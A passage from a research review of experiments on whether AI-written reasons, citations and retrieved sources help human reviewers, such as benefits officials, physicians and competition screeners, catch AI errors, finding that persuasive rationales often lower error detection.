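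The reasons for wrong answers usually applied real medical criteria to faint or ambiguous features, and seldom mentioned absent ones. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone who compared that sentence with the picture would have found some support for it. When the classifier was right, laypeople preferred written reasons to heat maps and similar images, most noticeably among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor quality.

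Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the answer with written reasons raised it by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong AI answers hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any group. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it.

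That may be true, but these numbers can't establish it. Physicians who would have been wrong anyway can't lose accuracy by accepting a wrong answer, and with accuracy at 11.5 percent, most physicians would have been wrong. A physician who replaced their own mistaken diagnosis with the AI's mistaken one would count as unaffected. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But part of that comparison counts people as deferential if they misdiagnosed every image that the AI did, which would include anyone who didn't know the answers.

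Written reasons had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). This could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion. Physicians also seemed to defer more when they saw the AI's answer and written reasons before making their own diagnosis. The share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than among those who diagnosed first, although each group had only about 20 people. An official who starts from a draft refusal also sees the AI's answer first, which is the riskier order.

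### Good writing, confidence and false reassurance

Developers often choose among explanations by rating the text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated explanations improve decisions. A program predicted a household's weekly electricity use near Paris, and a standard method called SHAP divided each prediction among its inputs, such as consumption in earlier weeks. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then turned the figures into short explanations of a kind that had scored at least 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same models also stood in for human readers, so the results are about language models rather than people.

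In one task, readers estimated how far off each prediction was. They chose the right range 45.0 percent of the time without an explanation, 47.9 percent with the matching explanation, and 45.8 percent with a mismatched one written for a different week. These differences could be due to chance. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. The increase was statistically significant for the matching explanation and just short of significance for the mismatched one. Both increases were small, but the mismatched explanation raised average confidence more than half as much as the matching one, even though it contained no useful information about the prediction.

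The most worrying result came when Lukassen and colleagues altered the past consumption figures to look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, which made the predictions unreliable. Readers flagged 30 percent of these predictions without explanations, but only 15 percent with them. The explanations were faithful in that they correctly described how the program had used the false figures, yet they made the error harder to catch. Similarly, if someone had typed the wrong discharge date into Ms. Doyle's file, a faithful rationale would repeat it, worded as confidently as if it were correct.

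The readers also raised fewer false alarms when they had explanations, wrongly flagging 1.7 percent of sound predictions instead of 5 percent. Combining the false-alarm rate with the rate at which they caught bad predictions gives a *d*′ of about 1.1 with or without explanations. With explanations, the readers could tell good predictions from bad about as well as without them, but they trusted all predictions more.

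Language models are evidently a poor substitute for human readers in at least some tasks. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task was to tell human writing from AI writing with the help of explanations. A language model standing in for a participant was right 76.4 percent of the time, while real participants were close to chance. Ordinary explanations raised people's accuracy on human-written texts from 55 percent to between 60 and 63 percent, but none raised their accuracy on AI-written texts above 50 percent.

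*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that people's ratings of forecasters' written explanations were a poor guide to the accuracy of the forecasts. The ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy and 0.62 with a measure of length, though length was practically unrelated to accuracy.

Evidence on whether reasons make people more confident is mixed. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when participants saw the AI's answer, and stayed at about that level (48.8 percent) when they also saw a written explanation or a heat map. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence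 was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 whether or not people saw an explanation. An agency therefore can't assume that reasons will make its officials overconfident, or treat their confidence as evidence that the reasons are helping.

### Where written reasons helped

Cohen and colleagues also ran the experiment most favourable to written reasons. They gave 80 people logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with GPT-5's answers, 60 percent of which were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5 percent, and people who also read GPT-5's reasons scored 72.5 percent, better than the model alone. Reasons written by human experts brought the score to only 55.5 percent.

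Here the reasons seem to have improved people's judgement as well as their trust. People who saw the reasons accepted 89.2 percent of GPT-5's right answers, compared with 62.5 percent for people who didn't. When GPT-5 was wrong, those who saw the reasons found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for the others. An agency would want both effects, but each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

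An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, readers could not use the table to confirm any prediction about income or exam results. Ms. Doyle's deadline is more like an LSAT question, because a reviewer can check it.

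However, written reasons do not always help, even when reviewers can see all the evidence, as they could in the visual puzzles. When Cohen and colleagues gave similar puzzles to another 100 people, written reasons did not help significantly more than the AI's answer alone. People who read them recovered from only 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Comparing a paragraph with a grid of shapes may be hard work for reviewers. Written descriptions of maze routes also did not help in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

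The main positive result among specialists comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no help, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Those given step-by-step reasons were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those given the brief answer (*p* = 0.040).

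Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists judging the advice better, but their data on wrong advice don't support that explanation. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 percent of the time with step-by-step reasons and between 25 and 31 percent with the brief answer. GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80 percent of cases right compared with 75 percent for the brief answer. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect, although this excluded many informative cases.

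Radiologists who received the ranked list did much worse. When its first choice was wrong, they followed it 63 to 80 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities can seem complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with AI answers alone and 82.7 percent with explanations designed for their specialty. With the explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each dermatologist worked under both conditions, a design Haag excluded because practice in one condition can affect results in the next.

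In the successful experiments, therefore, readers either could work through the problem in the text or had specialist training. Only the LSAT experiment offers good evidence that written reasons helped people recover from the system's errors. The radiologists' advantage came largely from receiving better advice and accepting it when it was right.

### Lay readers, low stakes and weak models

People who expect more from written reasons could object that these experiments used untrained readers, decisions without consequences, and models that are now out of date. The table shows which of these limitations each experiment avoids.

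| Experiment | Trained readers | Real consequences | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues | No | No | No (GPT-4o) |
| Xu and colleagues, laypeople | No | No | No (GPT-4V) |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Yes | No | No (GPT-4V) |
| Lukassen and colleagues | No human readers | No | No (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1) |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | No | No | Partly (GPT-5) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Yes | No | No (GPT-4) |

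The objection about training has the most support. In Xu and colleagues' study, students deferred more than physicians did, and an experienced benefits official would probably recognise "reported 17 days later" as a misreading of Rule 14(2). But that official might have caught the error without any written reasons. Expertise can protect reviewers from bad reasons even when they gain nothing from good ones, and written reasons did not make the physicians in that study more accurate.

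The stakes were low in all the experiments, since no patient or claimant depended on the answers. Under the cost-benefit account of checking, people should check more carefully when an error would hurt someone. But working conditions may offset this effect in real reviews. Participants handled between 10 and 20 cases, and in most experiments the AI was wrong in at least one case in six, which is often enough to keep people suspicious. Officials with a long queue and a system that seldom errs have less reason to check. Experiments with working reviewers, such as one at MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, are a better test of these effects.

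The objection about models is harder to settle. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people who defer to them will be right more often, but the remaining mistakes may come with more convincing reasons. Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to the later models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences among the three styles. They therefore expect similar results from readers but have not tested this.

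The LSAT result suggests that better models could write more useful reasons. But Cohen and colleagues used GPT-5 for the LSAT questions and an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the written reasons in the visual puzzles. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether people did better because the problems were verbal or because the model was stronger.

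## Online experiments: what sources and citations add

A citation lets a reviewer check the system's reasons against a source the system did not write. An official who doubts the third sentence of Ms. Doyle's refusal can open Rule 14(2) and see when the 14 days begin. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help when they make an answer verifiable, cited reasons should raise the error detection rate. But a citation can reassure people who never open it. The best evidence comes from four experiments that counted the errors people caught. Other studies asked how much people trusted an answer, which doesn't show whether they caught its errors.

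### Retrieved passages against explanations

An early test came from Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players, so they were hard. Sixteen people saw only the claims. Four other groups of 16 also saw one of the following:

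- the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant;
- a short explanation by ChatGPT, written from those paragraphs, of why the claim was true or false;
- both the paragraphs and the explanation, with citations linking the two;
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

ChatGPT's single explanations reached the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

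| What people saw with the claim | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and cited explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Over all claims, people with the explanation scored 74 percent and took one minute per claim, while people with the passages scored 73 percent and took two and a half minutes, so an agency that looked only at these overall figures would choose explanations.

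The people with passages had an advantage over a reviewer because they never saw ChatGPT's verdict. Their 54 percent measures how well people judged the evidence for themselves, and is little guide to whether evidence helps someone who has been shown a wrong answer. The people with both the passages and the cited explanation are a better guide to that, since their position was closest to that of an official with a RAG rationale. They judged 43 percent of these claims correctly, compared with 35 percent for people with the explanation alone. In their introduction, Si and colleagues call this a significant reduction in overreliance, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test (*p* = 0.15).

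The participants also wrote down how they had decided. People who had only the explanation most often caught errors by noticing that ChatGPT had contradicted itself (41 percent of cases). In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, even though its explanation said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. People who also had the passages usually caught errors by reading the passages (63.5 percent of cases). They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they were evidently reading, but they still missed more than half of ChatGPT's errors.

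Showing readers explanations both for and against a claim raised their accuracy from 35 to 56 percent where ChatGPT's single explanation had been wrong, a significant gain, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent where the single explanation had been right. ChatGPT could argue for a false claim by inventing a fact. For example, it supported the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers by repeating that ranking, while its opposing explanation correctly put him fifth. Readers then had to choose between two confident explanations with no other information.

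The study had only sixteen people per group and used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. The result needed to be replicated with a newer model, preferably in a study where everybody saw the AI's answer.

### A newer test

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, came close to providing one. The researchers, at Australia's national science agency, used a model to extract five details, such as a study's location and main finding, from each of three news articles about threatened animals. The model made no mistakes, so they also had it write plausible wrong answers. On average, 30 percent of the answers each participant saw were wrong. Participants decided whether each answer was correct using the full article, the three paragraphs closest in wording to the answer, or an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

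People with the three paragraphs worked faster than people with the full article and were about as accurate. People with the explanation were also faster, but they accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors. They did so even though the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, contrary to its instructions. All the participants saw the AI's answers, so a hidden verdict cannot explain the difference here, although it might in the earlier experiment.

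Some of the planted errors were easy to find once someone looked. One moved a Scottish study to Alberta, which a reader could catch from any paragraph that mentioned Scotland. For more complex answers, Irons and colleagues suggest that sending people to the whole document may be more accurate. In Ms. Doyle's case, for example, a search based on the wording of her refusal would probably return Rule 14(2) and the call log but might well miss the discharge letter, which the refusal never mentions.

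### Sources with and without an explanation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the four experiments, which separated the effect of sources from that of explanations. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came alone and others with a paragraph of explanation, three links to web pages, or both. The researchers did not tell participants whether any answer was right.

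The table restates the results in the terms used for reviewers. The last column is *d*′, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, calculated here from the group averages.

| What came with Theta's answer | Error detection rate | Harmful override rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
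| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

The detection rates are low, and two values of *d*′ are negative, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Without help, participants found Theta's wrong answers more believable than its right ones.

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, as citations are supposed to do. But when people had both explanations and sources, they caught only 23.1 percent of the errors, hardly more than when they had the answer alone.

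Adding an explanation to the sources left *d*′ nearly unchanged, so it mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's output. The same calculation on Si and colleagues' figures gives a *d*′ of about 0.91 with passages alone and 0.95 with passages and a cited explanation. In both experiments, the explanation lowered error detection by 9 to 11 points and did little or nothing to help people tell when the AI was right. As with the skin images, overall accuracy would still rise whenever the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time.

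Kim and colleagues took Theta's explanations from ChatGPT and added links from Perplexity, a search product, afterwards. The links were therefore unfaithful, meaning that they were not the basis of Theta's answers, but they still helped people catch errors. This supports Fok and Weld's view that a reader can verify a single answer without knowing how the system reached it. The benefit also depended on the quality of the links, which all led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. The experiment therefore does not show how people fare with the outdated or incomplete sources that de Martim expects from legal systems.

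Contradictions also helped people catch errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People caught 30.3 percent of the errors when the explanation was inconsistent and 16.7 percent when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons, but explanations in the 2023 experiment revealed errors in the same way.

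Ms. Doyle's refusal would also have contradicted itself if it had quoted Rule 14(2) in full. The model left out "of discharge", the words most likely to alert a reader who did not open the rule.

### Exact quotations and highlights

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people also checked cited sentences fastest when the sentences quoted their sources word for word. Rewording the quotations added more than 40 percent to the checking time, and some freer summaries took up to three times as long. Freer sentences tended to have more citations to check. Quoted sentences averaged 1.2 citations, while sentences from one system combining GPT-4 with a search tool averaged 3.1.

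Faster checking is an improvement only if reviewers catch as many errors, and a test of highlighting suggests that they may not. *HoT* (2025) has a model repeat the question with the key facts marked, then mark where its answer uses each fact. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes per answer to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems were right. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

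Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 without them. They accepted 84 percent of the right answers, up from 79 percent, but caught only 55 percent of the wrong ones, down from 72 percent. On these averages, *d*′, a measure of how well students told right answers from wrong ones, falls from about 1.39 to 1.14, so the highlights may have made students less discerning as well as more trusting. Results varied widely between students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

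*HoT* argues that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are right much more than half the time. The arithmetic is correct. If a model were right 90 percent of the time, these students would reach about 82 percent accuracy with highlights and 78 percent without. But a student who accepted every answer unread would reach 90 percent, so an accuracy gain that comes from deferring more is a poor reason to use highlights as a review aid.

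The highlights showed students which facts the model had used, which may have made it harder for them to notice a fact it had overlooked. An official might have the same trouble if a system highlighted "14 days" in Rule 14(2) but not "of discharge". However, the students already had the question or passage in front of them, and highlights may be more useful to a reviewer who has to find a sentence in a long document.

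### What the error counts support

Together, these experiments favour giving reviewers the source text and little of the model's argument for its answer. People caught fewer errors when they read that argument than when they read passages or followed links. This result held across three research teams and models several years apart.

The case for adding citations to a full written rationale is weaker. Adding sources or passages to an explanation helped somewhat, raising detection of the AI's errors from 17 to 23 percent in one experiment and from 35 to 43 percent in another. But on cases the AI got wrong, people with a cited explanation did about as well as people who saw only Theta's answer, and in the older experiment they did slightly worse than people who saw no AI output. An agency could show its officials Rule 14(2), the call log and the discharge letter first, and the draft reasons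 only after they had formed a view. None of the four experiments tested that order.

All of this assumes that the search found the right passages. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5 percent of the claims. When some evidence was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy dropped from 80 to 68 percent, and people also became less accurate. The drop was especially large for people who had the passages, who were missing the same evidence as ChatGPT.

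### How often people open the sources

Citations lose much of their benefit because people seldom open them. Of the 308 people who saw Theta's answers, 189 never clicked on a link, and participants opened a source in only 26 percent of the cases where they could have. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source usually accepted the answer. They caught the error 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose when to click, so part of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open a source.

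Other studies found even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people asked ChatGPT their own questions and checked the citations for fewer than 10 percent of the answers that had any. Hovering over a citation to see the web address counted as a check, even without visiting the page. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over about 22 percent of references and clicking on about 12 percent. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

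People also do not seem to know which answers need checking. When Theta gave sources without an explanation, participants opened them 28 percent of the time, whether Theta was right or wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) likewise found no significant difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers when they had no information about the model's uncertainty. Two kinds of uncertainty display changed that, but a third did not. With one, people reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. With the other, they clicked on links for 20.4 percent of wrong answers and 11.8 percent of right ones, and ran about twice as many web searches for the wrong ones. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of a check against the chance of finding an error. An accurate signal of where errors are likely could help people find more of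 them with only a few checks.

Working officials might check more than participants paid a few dollars. When Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate of clicking on sources was 64 percent. Being observed may have made them more diligent, but an agency can also observe its reviewers, for instance by logging whether they opened the cited documents.

### What citations do to trust

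Citations raise trust even among people who don't read them. Ding and colleagues gave 303 people answers with zero, one or five citations and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 10. Answers with citations scored higher, and one citation raised trust as much as five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions. People trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations, but more than answers with none. Answers whose random citations people had checked lost this advantage, averaging 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations.

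Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. They used real AI summaries from Google on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Reference links made people trust the summaries more and feel more willing to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results. But people who trusted the AI more spent less time on its results, so the trust that links create could reduce the checking that links encourage.

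The two experiments had different results on whether people trust bad citations less than good ones. One possible reason is that a random citation from someone else's question can look absurd as soon as people see its address, while an invented link can look appropriate. An out-of-date version of Rule 14(2) would also look appropriate.

Additional information can also lead people to trust the better answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question from a RAG system. The researchers had made one answer in each pair worse by giving the system poor passages or none. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with added information about sources, support for each statement, or how much of the topic the answer covered. They preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and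 in 165 with the additional information.

Much of this effect probably came from the warnings. The added information was always truthful, and some of the poor answers came with an explicit statement that the response had "no traceable origin". A deployed system would rarely flag its own mistakes this way, and it would give no such warning if it attached a plausible source to each wrong answer.

Łajewska and Balog also report that sources raised trust on factual and technical questions, while people largely ignored them on subjective ones. "Sources are not needed for subjective questions", one worker wrote. The finding rests on comments like this one, and the tests of sources used mostly factual questions, so it needs further study. If the pattern is real, a citation would influence a reviewing official who is checking a deadline much more than one who is deciding whether to believe Ms. Doyle.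 Łajewska and Balog also describe source information as having the strongest effect, but it ranks second in their own counts. It moved 23 judgements from the worse answer to the better one, while links for each statement moved 27.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an unusual kind of citation that shows the calculation behind a number. A chatbot reports that 31.3 percent of a shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their purchase before checkout. Hovering over the figure shows that 67.3 percent put something in the cart and 36 percent reached checkout. The reader can see that 31.3 is the difference between the two, so it is a percentage of all those visitors, not just those who put something in the cart.

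In two experiments with 90 people each, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate than they did without an explanation, and incorrect claims seem less accurate. This is more useful than a general rise in trust. However, the second experiment, which included the incorrect claims, used a version of the software that checks claims against the data before adding citations, so the software had already done part of the reviewer's work. Participants rated how accurate the claims seemed but did not have to act on their ratings.

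*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between rating and acting. It describes software that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches each with evidence from research papers, and flags claims that have no support. The software also lists claims in the papers that the answer left out, which in Ms. Doyle's case might have included the discharge date. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this software and once with ordinary citations. With the software, they trusted the model significantly less but did not change its text significantly more. They valued the detailed breakdown but found that it cluttered the screen, and they were short of time. An official with four minutes for a file could likewise doubt a draft and still sign it.

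## Field experiments with working reviewers

Professional reviewers know the rules better than online volunteers do, but they also have a queue of cases to clear, and either difference could change how written reasons affect them. Three experiments used real work, professional reviewers or both. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 2024 working paper) studied how people screen entries to MIT Solve, a competition for social ventures. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested RECTIFIER, a RAG tool that finds patients who qualify for a heart-failure trial. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (*Explainability and Hate Speech*, 2024) timed content moderators at Snapchat.

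| Experiment | Did the system use retrieval? | Did reviewers see reasons? | Did the researchers measure error detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Solve | No | Yes, in one of three conditions | Yes, in a later version, against an expert panel |
| RECTIFIER | Yes | The hospital group describes none | No |
| Snapchat moderators | No | Yes, in two of three settings | Yes, with planted errors |

The trial of the only RAG system is also the only one that did not measure whether reviewers caught errors.

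### Screening entries to a competition

MIT Solve received more than 2,200 applications in 2024. Its staff normally reject about half of all entries before outside judges see them. Two screeners read each entry independently and confer if they disagree. An entry has to meet five criteria:

- it is complete, appropriate and intelligible;
- it has at least reached the prototype stage;
- it addresses the question that the competition set;
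- it relies on technology;
- it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

Regular screeners told Lane and colleagues that the first and last criteria were matters of opinion and the other three were matters of fact. The researchers call these two sets of criteria subjective and objective.

Lane and colleagues drew 48 entries at random from the 531 in a competition on health equity and had GPT-4 assess each one against each criterion. The prompts included examples of entries that staff had passed or rejected the year before. The paper describes no search of a document collection, so this was not RAG. The model wrote out its reasoning, then a short explanation, then a percentage for how likely the entry was to meet the criterion. If an entry scored below 75 percent on any criterion, the model recommended rejecting it. The researchers chose that cut-off to match the organisers'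 aim of rejecting more than half of the entries, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. The outcome for an entry that scored 70 percent on a criterion thus depended on the cut-off as well as on the model's reasons. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 entries and rejecting 28.

The 228 screeners included 20 MIT Solve staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, so fewer than a third of the screeners had any professional connection with the work. Each person screened entries in two of three conditions: with no AI, with the AI's recommendation on each criterion, or with the recommendation and about 200 words of reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per entry. Everyone could read the whole entry and open an AI-written summary, so even people in the "no AI" condition could get a little help from AI.

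The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched the AI's in the 2024 paper. Screeners in the first column never saw the AI's recommendation, so their figures show how often screeners would have agreed with it anyway.

| What the AI recommended | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective grounds | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
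| Reject on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Recommendations influenced people in all three rows, but adding reasons made a further difference only in the last one. A screener can check the entry to see whether a prototype exists, so a paragraph about it adds little. Nothing in the entry settles whether it deserves a judge's time, and on that question the AI's argument shifted another 12 percent of decisions. In Ms. Doyle's case, written reasons would therefore influence an official more when deciding whether to believe her than when checking a deadline. Łajewska and Balog's study suggested the opposite for citations.

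The AI swayed the 72 people connected with MIT Solve as easily as it swayed the students, except that when it gave reasons for passing an entry, it influenced the students more. Zewe reports a different result from the skin-image experiments, where non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong and clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. One reason may be that physicians train for years to make diagnoses that turn out right or wrong, while people who screen competition entries seldom find out whether they chose well. But with only 72 experts, the study could have missed a moderate difference between them and the students.

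### What the mouse clicks show

Software also counted mouse clicks for everyone except the 20 staff. When the AI gave reasons for rejecting an entry on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Nearly tripling the number of clicks was associated with 33 percent higher odds of passing the entry, relative to the pattern among people without AI. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds and gave no reasons, the same increase in clicks was associated with 19 percent lower odds of passing it. Lane and colleagues suggest that these people had to search the entry for the AI's grounds, and that screeners who are given reasons don't have to.

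The click data can't confirm that explanation, though it is plausible. Screeners decided how much to click, so someone who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to find support for overruling it. A click also doesn't show what the person read, or whether the override was correct. Average clicks hardly differed between the three conditions. The time people took hardly differed either, perhaps because of the timer. An agency could usefully log its officials' clicks to learn who opened the file, but more clicks need not mean better decisions.

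### Whether the decisions improved

Agreement with the AI is good only if the AI is right. All versions of the MIT Solve paper compare the screeners' decisions with other people's judgement of the entries, but the results differ between versions.

In a supplementary analysis in the 2024 version, Lane and colleagues used outside judges' ratings and found that people who saw only recommendations selected better entries than either people with no AI or people who also saw reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report on the same 228 people and 48 entries, and count 3,002 decisions. In that version, both groups with AI did better than people without it, and adding reasons brought no improvement over recommendations alone. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*,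 the newest version, from 2026, concludes that recommendations alone improved decisions and that recommendations with reasons did not.

The versions differ on whether people who read the AI's reasons did better than people with no AI. In every version, though, people who read the reasons did no better than people who saw only the recommendation. Marusich and colleagues also found no benefit from adding reasons in their online study.

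The 2026 version used a panel of four experts as its benchmark, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by the technology consultancy Okoone. A false positive is an entry that a screener passed but the panel would have rejected, and a false negative is the reverse. Explanations reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives, because people were especially willing to follow a recommendation to reject when it came with an explanation. The paper calls a correct departure from the AI a "productive override" and concludes, in a passage quoted by Wright, that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

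This is direct evidence that reasons can lower error detection in a realistic task, although neither Wright nor Okoone gives the detection rates. The 2024 figures suggest how large the effect might be, if we assume that the AI's wrong rejections on subjective grounds were as persuasive as its other subjective rejections. Of every 100 such wrong rejections, people with no AI would have passed 76, people who saw only the recommendation would have passed 56, and people who also saw reasons would have passed 44.

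The same figures help explain why following the AI more often did not improve decisions. If reasons increase the AI's influence equally whether it is right or wrong, they improve decisions only when the AI is right more than half the time. The extra influence was on subjective rejections, where people without AI had disagreed with it in three cases out of four. The AI may have been wrong in many of those cases.

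Readers can easily mistake stricter reviewing for better reviewing. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the 2024 version, describes people with AI help as "more discerning" because they rejected more entries. People with no AI passed 68 percent of entries, those given recommendations passed 62 percent, and those given reasons passed 57 percent. According to the 2026 account, the additional rejections by the group given reasons included many entries that the panel would have kept.

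The panel's verdicts are also opinions. Screeners explained in interviews that people tend to give an entry the benefit of the doubt when they have no clear reason to reject it. If the experts did the same, some of the AI's "errors" only reflect a stricter standard, and Lane and colleagues point out that MIT Solve may need one because it can't send every promising entry to its judges. The later accounts by Wright and Okoone also overstate the screeners' experience, describing all 228 as experienced evaluators when most were students. About 63 people screened each entry, so one person's decision probably mattered much less than an official's signature on a refusal of benefit.

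Even so, the result is uncomfortable for an agency like Ms. Doyle's. Her draft refusal is a recommendation to reject with written reasons, the combination that did most to stop people from correcting the AI. Okoone reports that the researchers see a possible use for such reasons in fraud detection and quality control, where an organisation may want cautious reviewers. In a benefits office, claimants would bear the consequences of that caution. The researchers also propose testing reasons on both sides of a question, as Si and colleagues did. In interviews, several screeners made the simpler suggestion that they form a view before seeing the AI's.

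### Finding patients for a heart-failure trial

RECTIFIER is closer to the systems that agencies use, because it retrieves passages from a person's file and applies rules to them. The heart-failure trial has 6 criteria for including patients and 17 for excluding them. Coded fields in the electronic record settle 10 of these. The other 13, such as whether a patient has symptoms of heart failure, depend on what doctors wrote in their notes. The developers phrased each of these 13 as a question. RECTIFIER searches the patient's notes from the previous two years for relevant passages, and GPT-4 uses them to answer the question. If the search misses the only note that mentions a disqualifying drug, GPT-4 has to answer without that information.

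Before the trial, the developers compared the answers of the tool and of the trained staff who normally read the charts with those of a specialist, who did not know what either had answered. The review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that the tool was right 97.9 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the criterion, and the staff 91.7 to 100 percent. Over all the criteria together, the tool correctly identified 92.3 percent of the eligible patients and 93.9 percent of the ineligible ones, compared with 90.1 and 83.6 percent for the staff.

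These results are good, and they were scored against an answer key. But they measure the tool and the staff separately, so they don't show how well the staff would correct the tool.

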